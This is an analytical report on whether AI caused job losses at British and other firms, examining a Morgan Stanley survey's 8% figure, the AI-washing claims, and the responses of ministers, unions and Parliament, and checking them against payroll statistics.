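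The workers' union objected, and the bank faced a challenge at the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The bank then reversed the redundancies, called its decision an "error" and apologised, according to IBISWorld's *The Doorman Fallacy*. Affected staff could choose between their old jobs, other work at the bank and an exit package. The bank admitted in a statement quoted by Quartz that it "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations".

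This is a clear case of an employer cutting jobs before measuring what the technology could do. Running the bot alongside the staff for a few months would probably have shown how it affected call numbers before anyone lost a job. But the case involved only a few dozen people, and the public learned of the mistake because a union took it up. If the bank had left 40 posts empty and quietly advertised them again six months later, few people outside would have noticed. The known reversals are therefore likely to be a small and unusual sample of all reversals.

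Other companies often listed as examples are less clear cases. TechSpot reports that Ford was rehiring and promoting more than 350 veteran engineers because its AI systems had been built without their largely undocumented knowledge and were missing problems. IBM's AI handles about 94% of routine questions to its personnel department, and the company has announced plans to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States. It gave a different reason from Ford's, saying it feared running out of experienced staff in a few years. IBM's total headcount had grown in the meantime, according to IBISWorld, so it seems more likely that the company was moving people to other work than undoing a mistake.

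### What executives expected and what they did

In McKinsey's summer 2025 survey, 32% of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to reduce their total workforce over the following year. In the survey a year later, Tinkoff and colleagues found that only 14% reported a reduction to which AI had contributed. Two-thirds reported little or no change, and 8% said AI had increased their workforce. The surveys covered 1,753 people in the first year and 1,521 in the second, and the 552 who answered both showed the same pattern.

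This result only partly supports Hinds's charge. It shows that executives expected AI to affect their workforces more than it did, which is the overconfidence she complained of. But if they had generally cut jobs because of that expectation, the reductions would have happened. At many firms, managers who expected cuts evidently waited or found that they still needed the staff.

McKinsey's 14% is hard to reconcile with the 60% in the Return on AI Institute's survey. They differ partly because McKinsey asked about the whole workforce and counted changes of less than 3% as "little or no change", while the institute's figure includes planned cuts and probably small ones. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that anticipatory cuts, however common, were mostly small.

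Even after the missed forecast, 39% of McKinsey's respondents in 2026 expected AI to reduce their workforce in the coming year, a larger share than in 2025.

Expectations of job cuts were higher still among finance chiefs at large British companies. Deloitte surveyed 66 of them between 17 September and 1 October 2026, and 52% expected to cut headcount because of AI over the next year, according to The Straits Times' *AI to cut headcount at more than half of British firms* (2026). Two-thirds said they had achieved just a quarter of the changes they ultimately expected from AI, and only a third thought it would help raise profit margins within a year.

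About 34 of the 66 expected to cut jobs and about 22 expected AI to help margins, so at least a dozen expected job cuts without any early benefit to margins. That sounds very much like Hinds's complaint, but there are more innocent explanations, such as redundancy payments using up the first year's savings or competitors forcing prices down. With only 66 people in the survey, the 52% figure for expected job cuts could also easily be ten points too high or too low.

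These finance chiefs do not represent British employers in general. CIPD, the professional body for personnel managers, had 2,019 British employers surveyed in autumn 2025, with results weighted to represent employers of every size and industry. Only one in six expected AI to reduce their headcount. Opinion may have shifted in the year between the two surveys, but company size probably explains much of the difference.

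### Whether British boards are worse

Hinds's claim about Britain has the least support of the three. Britain came last in Morgan Stanley's survey mainly because of weak hiring, which doesn't necessarily mean that boards cut jobs before measuring whether AI worked.

In the Return on AI Institute's survey, more than half of British organisations reported getting a great deal of value from AI, against 38% of American ones, although CFOtech Asia notes that the two countries had similar levels of staff training and experience with AI. If these responses are taken at face value, British boards had better grounds for cutting jobs than American boards did. Hinds might answer that executives who are pleased with AI but haven't measured its effects are the ones she was criticising. The institute's announcement doesn't include the number of anticipatory cuts in each country, which would help to settle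 the matter.

Shareholder pressure, the first reason she gives, also doesn't easily explain why Britain stands out. American executives answer to shareholders too, and their firms were adding jobs.

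## The view that AI is an excuse for ordinary cost-cutting

Unlike Hinds, some critics doubt that AI was the reason for the job cuts. They suspect companies of AI-washing, which means blaming AI for cuts made for other reasons.

The best-known statement of this view is Oxford Economics' *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy* (2026). The consultancy published the briefing on 7 January, nearly three weeks before Bloomberg reported the British job losses, so it was not a response to Morgan Stanley's survey. ITPro cited the briefing in its story on the survey as a reason to doubt that AI was replacing workers.

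ITPro also overstated the claim. It wrote that companies were blaming AI for traditional restructuring, as if this were true of job cuts in general. Oxford Economics had written only that "we suspect some firms" were presenting layoffs as good news.

### The Oxford Economics briefing

Oxford Economics accepted that AI might already be eliminating jobs in some vulnerable industries, but it questioned the scale. It drew on the reasons American employers give when they announce layoffs, as counted by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction*, reports that employers blamed AI for nearly 55,000 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2025, or 4.5% of the total, and market and economic conditions for 245,000. By comparison, 1.5 million to 1.8 million American workers lose their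 jobs each month.

AI's share of job cuts has since grown a lot. In the first eleven months of 2026, employers blamed it for 142,393 cuts, 21% of the total, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN. Part of the rise comes from a fall in other layoffs. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, puts all announced cuts at 692,510, down from 1,170,821 a year earlier, and more than half of that drop was in government jobs. If the total hadn't fallen, AI's share would have been about 12%, still well over twice the figure Oxford Economics used.

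These numbers can't settle the argument. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) notes that Challenger records the reasons employers give for cuts, not the actual causes. If blaming AI became more fashionable in 2026, AI's share of cuts would have risen even if it replaced nobody. The monthly figures are also erratic. Cuts blamed on AI rose more than sixteenfold between October and November 2026, to 20,992. AI can't have improved that much in a month, so a few big announcements probably account for the jump. For instance, Procter & Gamble said in November that it planned to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

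Oxford Economics used productivity data to check whether AI was replacing workers, since the data don't depend on what companies say. If AI were doing the work of people who had left, each remaining worker would account for more output and productivity growth should accelerate, but in most advanced economies it hadn't. Oxford Economics concluded that businesses were mostly still experimenting with AI, but acknowledged that gains from a new technology can take years to appear.

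That is good evidence against AI replacing workers across a whole economy, but weaker evidence against job losses at a minority of firms. If firms employing a tenth of a country's workers raised their output per worker by 11.5%, the average gain in Morgan Stanley's survey, national productivity would rise by a little over 1%. A weak year for sales could hide that increase. Productivity growth and job losses also don't always go together. American firms in the survey reported similar productivity gains while adding jobs.

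Oxford Economics suspected that weak demand and earlier overhiring had caused some of the layoffs that companies blamed on AI. Deloitte's *Is AI driving unemployment?* similarly argues that companies were controlling costs after the inflation of 2021–22 and the interest rate rises that followed, and that technology firms were cutting staff they had hired around the pandemic. Deloitte cites an analysis of millions of job advertisements in which the hiring slowdown began in mid-2022, six months before the launch of ChatGPT.

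AI therefore can't have started the slowdown. It could still have contributed to it in the year to autumn 2025, the period Morgan Stanley asked about, but by then British employers also faced higher National Insurance and a higher minimum wage.

The briefing also describes how AI could lead to job losses without replacing anyone. According to ITPro's *Businesses aren't laying off staff because of AI*, Oxford Economics suggested that companies may have to cut other budgets, including wages, to pay for trying out AI. The Irish Times (2026) reports that Atlassian, an Australian software company, said in March 2026 that cutting 1,600 roles would "self-fund further investment in AI". An executive at such a company could truthfully tell Morgan Stanley that AI had led to job losses, even though it had not taken over anyone's work.

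### Why a company would blame AI

Oxford Economics argued that attributing job cuts to AI "conveys a more positive message to investors" than blaming weak demand or admitting that managers mistakenly hired too many people. Uri Gal, a professor at the University of Sydney Business School, likewise told Reuters in November 2026 that a firm presenting job cuts as part of an AI transformation "can appear innovative and forward-looking".

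Gal was discussing Qantas, the Australian airline, which had just announced 850 job cuts in what it called an AI-driven overhaul. Jose and Chen (2026), in *Australian companies face ‘AI washing’ claims after wave of job cuts, offshoring*, report that some of the work would go to the consulting firm Accenture, mainly in India, and that AI would later transform it. Gal asked why the work had to move to other people first if AI was making the jobs redundant. Qantas did not respond to the concerns about AI-washing. This case was easy to spot because the airline also announced the offshoring. If it had only cut 850 jobs and credited AI, outsiders would have had much less evidence for questioning its explanation.

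Morgan Stanley's own European strategists noted that European stock markets have increasingly rewarded firms that sustainably reduce headcount, according to Pound Sterling Live. This gives companies a reason to cut jobs whatever explanation they offer, so it supports Hinds's point about shareholder pressure at least as much as it supports the claim of AI-washing. AI-washing benefits a company only if investors prefer cuts credited to AI over other cuts.

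It isn't clear that investors reward companies for linking job cuts to AI. The Financial Times examined a year of such announcements, in an article that The Irish Times reprinted, and found that share prices rose the next day in fewer than half the cases. Over the following 30 trading days, companies that cited AI did almost 10% worse than the Nasdaq, an American share index with many technology companies.

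Many of the companies were software makers whose shares had already fallen in a sell-off linked to AI, and the shares might have fallen further if the companies had blamed poor sales. A comparison with similar companies that cut jobs without mentioning AI would be more informative. Executives can also misjudge investors. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton business school, told Fortune that companies credit AI with work it hasn't yet done "because that's what they think investors want to hear".

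### Amazon and Atlassian

ITPro's story on the Morgan Stanley survey mentioned two companies that had given reasons other than AI for their cuts, but both are poor examples for the sceptics.

Amazon announced 14,000 white-collar job cuts in October 2025. Chief executive Andy Jassy then told investors on a call that the decision was "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least", according to Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025). He put the cuts down to the company's culture after a period of fast growth. But Singh (2025) points out in *It's culture, not costs or AI* that an earlier post on Amazon's blog had linked the same cuts to the rise of AI.

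Atlassian cut 150 customer service jobs in 2025 and said that AI was not replacing them. ITPro's *Atlassian denies AI is behind customer service job cuts* reports the company's explanation that customers needed less help because its products had improved. The same statement mentioned that customers could now help themselves through AI built into the contact form. When it made its 1,600 cuts in March 2026, Atlassian (2026) wrote that it would be "disingenuous to pretend" that AI didn't change the number of roles it needed in certain areas.

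Employers also have motives to deny that AI played a part in job cuts, so anyone who distrusts companies that attribute cuts to AI has no good reason to trust those that deny it. Staff will be less willing to use AI tools if they think the tools will put them out of work, and on the day of Atlassian's 2025 cuts its co-founder Scott Farquhar was telling an audience that everyone should use AI daily. Some companies probably exaggerate AI's part in their job cuts while others hide it, and it is hard to know which is more common.

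### Job cuts too widespread for AI to explain

De Lima, Johnston and Malin give stronger evidence for the sceptics in a 2026 report for S&P Global, a financial data company. They looked at staff numbers in the S&P Global 1200, an index of large companies around the world. In January 2026, 994 of the companies (83%) had fewer employees than a year earlier, and only 153 had more. The analysts concluded that AI could not be the only cause of reductions on this scale, and that in many cases other factors were probably at least as important.

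They also had a survey in which businesses reported whether adopting AI had raised or lowered their staff numbers. Among large enterprises, the share reporting losses was 8 percentage points higher than the share reporting gains. Comparing the 8 with the 83 exaggerates the contrast, because the 8 is the difference between two shares. It would be the same if 20% of large firms had cut jobs because of AI and 12% had added them. A company that lost ten people also counts the same in the 83% as one that lost ten thousand. Even so, it is hard to see how AI could have been the main reason for the losses at most of the shrinking companies.

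The same survey, which is separate from Morgan Stanley's, gives some support to the bank's finding that AI is reducing jobs in Britain. British businesses linked AI to job losses more often than to gains, with a balance of minus 6 points, against minus 5 worldwide, minus 2 in Germany and plus 9 in Italy. These figures are based on shares of firms, so they can't confirm a loss of 8% of jobs.

Job losses may often be a side effect of AI projects with other aims. In further S&P research, 24% of organisations named reducing headcount as an objective for AI, while 64% named more efficient processes.

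### An excuse or a bad reason

Oxford Economics and Hinds both criticised employers, but their criticisms conflict. If Oxford Economics is right about a particular company, AI was not the reason for its job cuts, whereas if Hinds is right, the company cut jobs because of AI, which was a bad reason. The two explanations lead to different predictions about what happens after the cuts.

| | If AI was an excuse | If AI was a premature reason |
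|---|---|---|
| Rehiring | The firm rehires when sales recover, or never if it had too many staff | The firm rehires when the AI falls short, even if sales are flat |
| Later productivity | No different from similar firms that cut jobs without mentioning AI | Work piles up or quality falls until the AI improves or people return |
| Jobs cut | Any that the firm can spare or move somewhere cheaper, including work AI can't do | Those that AI appears able to do, such as customer service |

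Some of the evidence on rehiring supports Hinds. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, cut hundreds of customer service jobs, saying AI could do the work, then hired people again after quality fell. The surveys in which executives regret replacing staff with AI also support her, since managers who had only used AI as an excuse would have little reason for that regret. But ITPro mentions research suggesting that companies often refill the lost jobs offshore or at lower pay, which looks more like ordinary cost-cutting.

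De Lima and colleagues found that British businesses had cut jobs in administration, customer service and finance. AI can plausibly take over tasks in all three, but this is only weak evidence that AI is a real motive for the cuts, because companies have been moving the same kinds of work abroad for decades.

Later productivity would probably separate the two explanations best, but researchers would need several years of company accounts to measure it.

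The technology site Tom's Hardware describes research which found that companies announcing AI layoffs rarely had a mature AI system ready to fill the roles. Hinds could call those cuts premature, while Oxford Economics could call the announcements spin. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing whether managers believed what they announced. Many may have half believed it, and cut staff they already wanted to lose in the hope that AI would do the work.

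### How well AI-washing explains the British figure

AI-washing is a better explanation for claims in press releases than for answers to Morgan Stanley's questionnaire. The bank hasn't said whether it promised the executives anonymity, but its public results contain only averages and name none of the firms, so no executive could raise a company's share price by telling the bank that AI had cut its workforce. The heaviest losses were at firms with 501 to 1,000 employees, and many companies of that size have no publicly traded shares. A wish to impress investors also doesn't easily explain the gap between British and American firms.

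Honest mistakes are a bigger worry than executives crediting AI with job cuts to show off. Deloitte attributes a 9.4% fall in the number of British shop assistants since 2023 to self-service checkouts. Morgan Stanley surveyed supermarkets, among other firms, and an executive who thinks of the newest checkouts as AI could have reported those losses as the result of AI.

Companies rarely announce that they have left a post empty, so a count of announced layoffs like Challenger's would miss about half of the job losses reported in the first survey. In the second survey, 15% of roles were not refilled and 12% were eliminated. Morgan Stanley also expects European banks to shed a fifth of their jobs over five years, mainly through attrition, early retirement and managed exits, according to The Next Web's *Morgan Stanley doubles its forecast*.

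Lisa Simon, chief economist at the workforce data company Revelio Labs, told the Financial Times that she didn't find the big layoff announcements credible, but that AI was "enabling a lot of the hiring decline", because staff can do a little more and companies have been able to recruit less. If she is right, Oxford Economics could be correct about the announcements and AI could still be reducing jobs at British firms, which stood out in the survey for how few people they hired.

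## What ministers, unions and parliamentarians said should be done

On 27 January, the day after Bloomberg's story, an MP asked ministers in a written question what the Morgan Stanley research meant for their policies and whether they would re-evaluate the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Keir Starmer had launched the plan as prime minister a year earlier to speed up the use of AI across the economy. The MP treated the finding as a fact about the whole country, writing that Britain had "experienced 8% net job losses from AI".

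Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, did not dispute the figure in his reply on 6 February, recorded in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He wrote that the government "notes the Morgan Stanley research" but that there was significant uncertainty about how AI would affect the labour market. He didn't say whether ministers would reconsider the action plan, though the rest of his answer suggested they would keep to it. He argued that the "single best way to protect jobs" was for British businesses to be competitive, so Britain had to win "the AI adoption race" and build up its own AI industry.

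### Whether faster adoption protects jobs

Narayan's argument depends on competition with other countries. A British firm that uses AI well can charge less than its foreign rivals or offer something better, so it wins customers and needs staff to serve them. If it is slow to adopt AI, it loses customers and has to cut jobs anyway. On this view, AI may eliminate some jobs at the firms that adopt it, but slow adoption would lead to greater losses.

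The survey can't refute this because it has no figures for firms without AI, but its findings are awkward for Narayan. The British firms that reported a net job loss of 8% had already adopted AI, as he recommended. American firms had also adopted it and gained jobs, which suggests that adoption alone doesn't determine whether firms gain or lose jobs.

If AI lets each worker produce 11.5% more, a firm has to sell 11.5% more to need the same number of workers. A car maker might manage that through exports, but a supermarket mostly takes customers from other British supermarkets, so any jobs it gains will probably be lost at rivals. Cheaper groceries would leave shoppers with more to spend elsewhere, which could create jobs, but Britain would get that benefit whether or not it was ahead of other countries.

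Narayan also assumed that new jobs would make up for the old ones. He cited growth in AI sector employment of 33% between 2023 and 2024, to 86,000. That is about 21,000 extra jobs, less than 0.1% of the 30.2 million employees on British payrolls. Two days earlier, Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, had told MPs that five AI growth zones, areas the government had chosen for data centres, were creating another 15,000 jobs, according to *AI* (2026) in Hansard, Parliament's official record. A warehouse worker who loses their job is unlikely to get one of these, and neither minister explained how they could.

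Kendall was more direct than Narayan about job losses. She said AI "will also displace jobs" and promised that the government would not leave people to cope on their own.

By July the government was still working out its explanation of how workers would gain. Narayan told the Commons Business and Trade Committee that public support for AI would last only if the benefits spread across places and people, according to the committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, complained that he had not heard any cabinet minister explain how higher productivity would raise pay. He asked Kate Dearden, the employment rights minister, whether she believed there was such a story. She replied, "We are absolutely creating one."

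Another member, John Cooper, described a visit to Newcastle University, where staff told the committee that a household-name company had come to them and said "Give us AI" without knowing what it wanted the technology for. Adopting AI faster would do little for that company's competitiveness, and if it cut staff at the same time, it would be doing what Rebecca Hinds complained about.

### The evidence ministers relied on

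When Narayan cited uncertainty, he was referring to the UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026). His department published it on 28 January, two days after Bloomberg's story. It reviews existing studies, collects no new data and doesn't mention Morgan Stanley.

The assessment starts with an International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate that about 70% of British workers are in occupations with tasks that AI could do or improve, against about 60% in the United States. The IMF divides these workers by whether people are likely to want a human in charge of the job, for example because of the harm a mistake could do. In Britain, 35% of workers have exposed jobs where AI is more likely to help them, and 32% have ones where it is more likely to take over tasks. The American shares are both 30%. The assessment includes the caveat that researchers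 haven't extensively checked such measures against what later happened to the jobs.

Actual use was much lower. Only about one in five British firms used AI or planned to, and fewer than a third of employees used it in the firms that had adopted it. In the department's survey, 56% of firms using AI reported a productivity gain, compared with nearly every firm in Morgan Stanley's. The firms the bank surveyed had more experience, but the gap also suggests that they were not typical British employers.

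The assessment found that hiring had fallen faster in occupations more exposed to AI, but that nobody had established AI as the cause. Most workers in an exposed occupation may have employers that have not installed AI. Many exposed occupations are also in industries that suffer when interest rates rise, as they did in 2022. A study using detailed Danish records found that workplaces adopting AI had neither created nor destroyed jobs at an unusual rate.

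Besides the question of cause, the assessment lists others it can't answer, including which groups face the greatest risk, how many new jobs AI is creating and how quickly displaced workers can move into them. The government planned to track these with regular indicators, including firms' use of AI, wages and how early-career workers are faring.

The assessment is a fair account of weak evidence, and it gave Narayan good grounds for not accepting the 8% as a national figure. But it doesn't support his claim that competitiveness through AI is the best protection for jobs. That claim depends on AI adoption making firms more productive, and the assessment says there is little robust evidence linking the two at the level of whole firms.

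The government gave the task of filling the gaps to the AI and the Future of Work Unit, which it launched the same day to study the effects of AI and advise departments. The unit's expert panel includes Mike Clancy, general secretary of the Prospect union. Its published work improves on what came before. In late 2025 the employment minister, Diana Johnson, said her department had made no current assessment of AI's effect on employment. In *Is The UK Jobs Market Ready For AI's 'Transitionary Shocks'?*, an article in The House, a magazine about Parliament, Vickers reported that a Whitehall source said officials had commissioned several pieces of research, "none of it for external consumption".

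### Training 10 million workers

Ministers most often responded to worries about jobs by offering training. On 28 January the government expanded a programme of free online courses, run with 23 technology companies, and set a target of training 10 million workers by 2030, according to the OECD's *UK AI Skills Hub* (2026). The courses teach people to use AI for drafting text, creating content and administration. Some take less than 20 minutes, and people who finish get a virtual badge, according to Workplace Journal's *Government expands AI training programme to upskill 10 million workers*. The government also set aside £27 million for local technology jobs, professional courses and graduate traineeships.

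The target looks within reach. A minister told the Lords on 13 July that the programme had already reached 1.7 million people, as Hansard's *Employment* (2026) records. That took thirteen months, a rate of roughly 1.6 million a year. To meet the target, the programme would have to reach between 1.8 million and 2.4 million people a year from then on, depending on whether "by 2030" includes 2030.

It is less clear whether the courses help. One peer cited reports that most courses on the government's website charged fees and some were tied to particular products. The minister agreed to look at the courses' quality. In April the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones had called the programme "not enough" and asked for personal learning accounts, which would let people choose their own training, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

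A short course may well help an office worker keep up with a changing job, but someone whose occupation is shrinking needs months of training and an income while they train. Carsten Jung of the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, told Vickers that people who quit their jobs to retrain lose all their income. Britain's unemployment benefit is the third lowest in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

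Training also doesn't make firms fill empty posts, and low hiring was the main reason Britain came last in the survey. Viscount Camrose, a Conservative peer, argued that AI had damaged recruitment itself, because employers were receiving more AI-written applications than they could handle and couldn't identify the qualified applicants. If he is right, a badge from a 20-minute course won't help an applicant stand out. Baroness Lloyd, responding as minister, pointed to existing guidance for recruiters and said she expected the new unit to consider the problem.

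### What the unions wanted

Responding to the finding, Kate Bell of the TUC told the Morning Star that she wanted proper investment in retraining, "genuine consultation", stronger rights at work and a share of any productivity gains for workers. She warned that without unions and regulation, AI could become another way to drive down wages and make work more intense.

In July the TUC's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) turned these aims into detailed proposals for the Business and Trade Committee. They include:

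- a legal right for unions to bargain over the introduction of AI, as well as over pay and hours
- a third of board seats for directors elected by workers, in firms with more than 250 employees
- compulsory assessments of how an AI system will affect a workplace
- a wealth tax, and equal rates of tax on capital gains and income

The TUC argues for bargaining partly on productivity grounds. It says AI has so far disappointed because employers routinely exclude the people who know how the work is done. For example, Commonwealth Bank's staff could probably have predicted some of the problems with its voice bot, but their union objected after the bank had cut the jobs. If the TUC is right, bargaining would help firms to use AI well, which is also what Narayan wants. However, the strongest evidence for this comes from employers that chose to involve their staff, and a reluctant employer forced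 by law to negotiate may simply introduce AI more slowly.

Bargaining would do less for people who don't yet have a job. A firm could promise its union that nobody will be dismissed and still shrink by hiring no one. The TUC's submission cites a King's College London study of British firms whose staff were highly exposed to AI. The fall in employment at those firms was almost entirely in junior jobs. Their average pay rose by more than £1,300, though average pay rises automatically when a firm has fewer juniors. A union that represents the remaining staff may have little reason to object.

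Asking for a share of the gains is also somewhat at odds with the TUC's belief that they "have yet to materialise". There would be gains to share now if executives are right that AI raised their productivity by 11.5%. But if the TUC is right, firms that cut jobs have saved on wages without producing more per worker, and a claim to a "digital dividend" would have to wait.

Ministers gave unions a bigger role in discussions about AI but no new power over how firms use it. On 8 July Dearden launched a consultation on technology that monitors workers or uses data about them to make decisions, with options ranging from guidance to regulation. This addresses one of the TUC's complaints, but a firm can cut jobs because of AI without monitoring anyone. When asked whether she planned to legislate on the unequal bargaining power of workers and employers, Dearden said she was gathering evidence.

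### A test of the worst case

On 25 February, the Labour peer Lord Pitkeathley of Camden Town told the Lords that the government did not appear to have tested a scenario in which job displacement by AI "materially outpaces job creation". He cited "estimates of net employment losses of around 8%" and suggested stress-testing the assumptions behind the government's policies (Hansard, *AI*, 2026).

Lord Leong, replying for the government, said Pitkeathley was right to raise these concerns. He then talked about training 10 million workers and the new unit, without agreeing to the test or refusing it.

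Pitkeathley applied the 8% figure beyond the group it covers, which is experienced AI users in five industries. Across all 30.2 million employees, it would mean 2.4 million jobs lost in a year, which the survey doesn't support. But a stress test doesn't need a likely number, and regulators regularly test whether banks could survive a severe recession that nobody is predicting. A similar test would show how far tax receipts would fall, what benefits would cost and how many training places people would need. This proposal depends less than any of the others on the survey being right, and it would cost very little.

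The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, had already done something similar. Vickers describes its report, in which AI displaces nearly 1.5 million workers in the most likely case. Redundancies come gradually, peaking at just under 100,000 a year around 2040. In the worst case, three million jobs disappear, redundancies peak at 274,000 a year in the mid-2030s, and new work takes ten years to catch up.

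Jobs may be lost faster than those forecasts suggest. If a tenth of British workers have employers experienced in using AI, an 8% loss would be about 240,000 jobs in a year, close to the institute's forecast for the worst year. About half of those might be posts left unfilled rather than redundancies. Jung also told Vickers that AI agents, which can carry out several steps of work without supervision, had brought the risk nearer than he had expected.

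The government has since promised work close to what Pitkeathley asked for. The AI Economics Institute, a research body it set up in June, plans to produce scenarios covering employment and the public finances, with different speeds of AI adoption and different ways the economy might adjust. The institute acknowledges in its prospectus that existing models rely on untested assumptions about how easily workers will find other jobs.

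### A levy on replacing workers

Neil Duncan-Jordan, the Labour MP for Poole, opened a Commons debate on 8 July and called for a levy on companies that replace large numbers of workers with AI, according to Hansard. He also wanted training subsidies, help for displaced workers to move into industries short of staff, and stronger social security.

In late 2025, Duncan-Jordan had similarly suggested that a business should pay the equivalent of National Insurance for each AI agent doing work that people used to do. Dan Tomlinson, a Treasury minister, rejected the idea. According to Duncan-Jordan, Tomlinson said that robots can't pay National Insurance because they aren't employees. Duncan-Jordan thought this missed the point of the idea, which was to replace the tax the state loses when a firm employs fewer people.

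Tomlinson's objection is weak, since Parliament can tax many things other than employees. The practical problems are harder to solve. To collect a levy, the tax authority would have to know how many workers AI had replaced, and so far that information comes mainly from companies. To avoid the levy, a chief executive who had told investors that AI made job cuts possible would tell the tax authority that poor sales caused them. Firms could also avoid a levy on large-scale replacement by leaving posts empty over several years, and a new company that used AI from the start would owe nothing because it had no workers to replace.

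One advantage of the levy is that it would make premature cuts more expensive, so a board would want better evidence that the AI worked before dismissing anyone. Allison Gardner, another Labour MP, suggested a similar check without the tax, in which employers would have to justify replacing people with an algorithm. She pointed out that the law restricts employers who sack people to rehire them on worse terms but doesn't stop them making such replacements.

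Duncan-Jordan's other tax proposals avoid the problem of counting replaced workers. He argued that Britain taxes income from work much more heavily than income from capital, which gives firms a reason to automate, and that the government should narrow the gap. Taxing capital more could discourage the investment in AI that ministers want, while taxing work less would reduce revenue. He also wanted the government to make AI companies pay the digital services tax and to raise its rate from 2% to the European average. That would raise money from AI companies but have little effect on a British employer's choice between software and staff, unless those companies raised their prices.

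### From Starmer to Burnham

The government's largest new step to improve the evidence was the AI Economics Institute. Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, had announced it by mid-April. It opened on 8 June as a joint body of the Treasury and Narayan's department, and took over the Future of Work Unit. It does not set policy, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026).

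Its chair is Simon Johnson, the Nobel Prize-winning economist who had warned with Acemoglu and Autor about technologies built purely for automation. In June he told the Financial Times that companies were using AI mainly to cut staff, according to Traders Union's *UK AI institute chair warns companies are using AI to replace white-collar*. His view is much closer to Morgan Stanley's warning than to Narayan's reply.

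The institute might eventually test the bank's finding. It is exploring access to data held by the tax authority and the Office for National Statistics. If it could match payroll records to firms' use of AI, it could see whether the workforces of firms using AI shrank compared with those of similar firms. More than 20 large companies have also agreed to share data on how they use AI, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have agreed to share insights. The companies are volunteers, and the AI developers have products to sell, so the payroll records would be more valuable.

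The Early Careers Jobs Alliance, which the government announced two days before the institute opened, is more practical. It has £20 million for employers, unions and young people to work out how firms can redesign entry-level jobs without abolishing them, according to the UK government's *Entry-level jobs support, AI bootcamps and tech training*. Clancy co-chairs the alliance, which has promised an initial report for the autumn. The same announcement included a pilot in north-west England that guarantees a paid apprenticeship to young people who complete an AI course.

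That guarantee deals with hiring more directly than the online courses. But the alliance is starting with digital and technology firms and will then expand to the eight sectors in the government's industrial strategy. Those sectors don't include retail, property or transport, three of the five industries in Morgan Stanley's January survey. Bell called the package a "good start" but wanted legal rights for workers over how employers introduce AI, according to Morning Star's *Labour's AI support package lacks 'concrete action,' unions say*.

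Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in the summer. By October he was looking for a Downing Street adviser to prepare for AI's effect on the workforce, particularly new graduates, according to EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026), which summarised a Guardian report. Narayan kept the AI brief under Burnham.

The new chancellor, John Healey, announced the AI part of his first Budget on 24 October. He said he shared "the concerns of working people" and promised £10 million a year to study how AI will reshape jobs, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The whole package was worth more than £600 million. The institute's share was an extra £23 million over three years, or less than 4%, while biological security alone got £165 million, according to Koopman's *Healey vows AI will not 'leave workers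 behind' in £600m Budget package* (2026). In the *Budget 2026 speech* four days later, Healey said he had rejected broad-based tax rises to give families and businesses breathing space. That would not rule out a levy on a few employers, but his priorities don't suggest much enthusiasm for one.

On 17 November Alan Milburn, a former cabinet minister, published a report on young people outside work and education, whose number had reached a million, and warned that "half measures" would not do. Kemp (2026), a local politician, complained in the blog post *Alan Milburn grossly underestimates the problems that will be caused by AI* that Milburn had not taken AI seriously enough.

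### How much the finding changed

Narayan's written answer and Bell's statement responded directly to the Morgan Stanley survey, and Pitkeathley's 8% figure almost certainly came from it. The main policies and proposals originated earlier.

| Policy or proposal in 2026 | What existed before the finding |
|---|---|
| Training for 10 million workers | A target of 7.5 million by 2030, with 11 companies |
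| AI and the Future of Work Unit | A recommendation in a review published in January 2025 |
| TUC proposals on bargaining and tax | A five-point strategy from August 2025 |
| Levy on replacing workers | Duncan-Jordan's tax on AI agents, from late 2025 |

The 7.5 million target appears in City AM's *Whitehall pledges skills drive as AI wounds UK's job market*. The Institute for the Future of Work says the recommendation for a unit came from its Pissarides Review, a study of work and wellbeing. The government could hardly have put together the larger training programme, the unit and the assessment in the two days between Bloomberg's story and their launch.

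The later measures are harder to link to the survey. Ministers presented the AI Economics Institute as a way to widen the unit's work, and neither its founding documents nor the announcement of the jobs alliance mentions Morgan Stanley. The survey may have made both easier to fund by adding to a general worry about jobs, but other news added to that worry too. Healey's package, for instance, came days after Barclays announced 5,000 job cuts in an efficiency drive involving AI.

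Even the Business and Trade Committee's inquiry was probably in preparation before Morgan Stanley's finding. techUK's *Priorities for growth* (2026) reported on 5 February that the committee had put AI and the future workforce first in its list of priorities for 2026. By then the committee had gathered written and spoken evidence on what the list should contain.

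## Whether British firms lost anything like 8% of their jobs to AI

Payroll records rule out the claim, made in the MP's question to ministers, that Britain as a whole lost 8% of its jobs to AI. Official figures published in April 2026 showed 74,000 (0.2%) fewer employees in February than a year earlier, according to Workplace Journal's *Job market softens as payrolls and vacancies fall* (2026). An 8% loss would be about 2.4 million people, more than 30 times as many.

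The survey asked about roughly autumn 2024 to autumn 2025, a worse year for jobs. ONS (2025) first estimated that payrolls fell by 171,000, or 0.6%, between November 2024 and November 2025. An 8% fall would have been about 2.4 million jobs, 14 times as many.

These are net figures, so in theory AI could have eliminated 2.4 million jobs while employers created 2.2 million others for unrelated reasons. But hiring on that scale would have shown up in vacancies, which were falling. Employers had 711,000 vacancies in the first three months of 2026, the fewest since early 2021.

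### What the payroll figures leave open

The national fall in employment doesn't contradict the survey's result, because the survey covered only firms that were in five industries and had used AI for at least a year. If those firms lost 8% of their jobs and employment everywhere else stayed the same, a national fall of 171,000 would mean that they employed about 2.1 million people, or 7% of all employees, which is a believable share. But AI would then have to account for the whole national fall, with no net job losses from higher employment taxes or weak demand.

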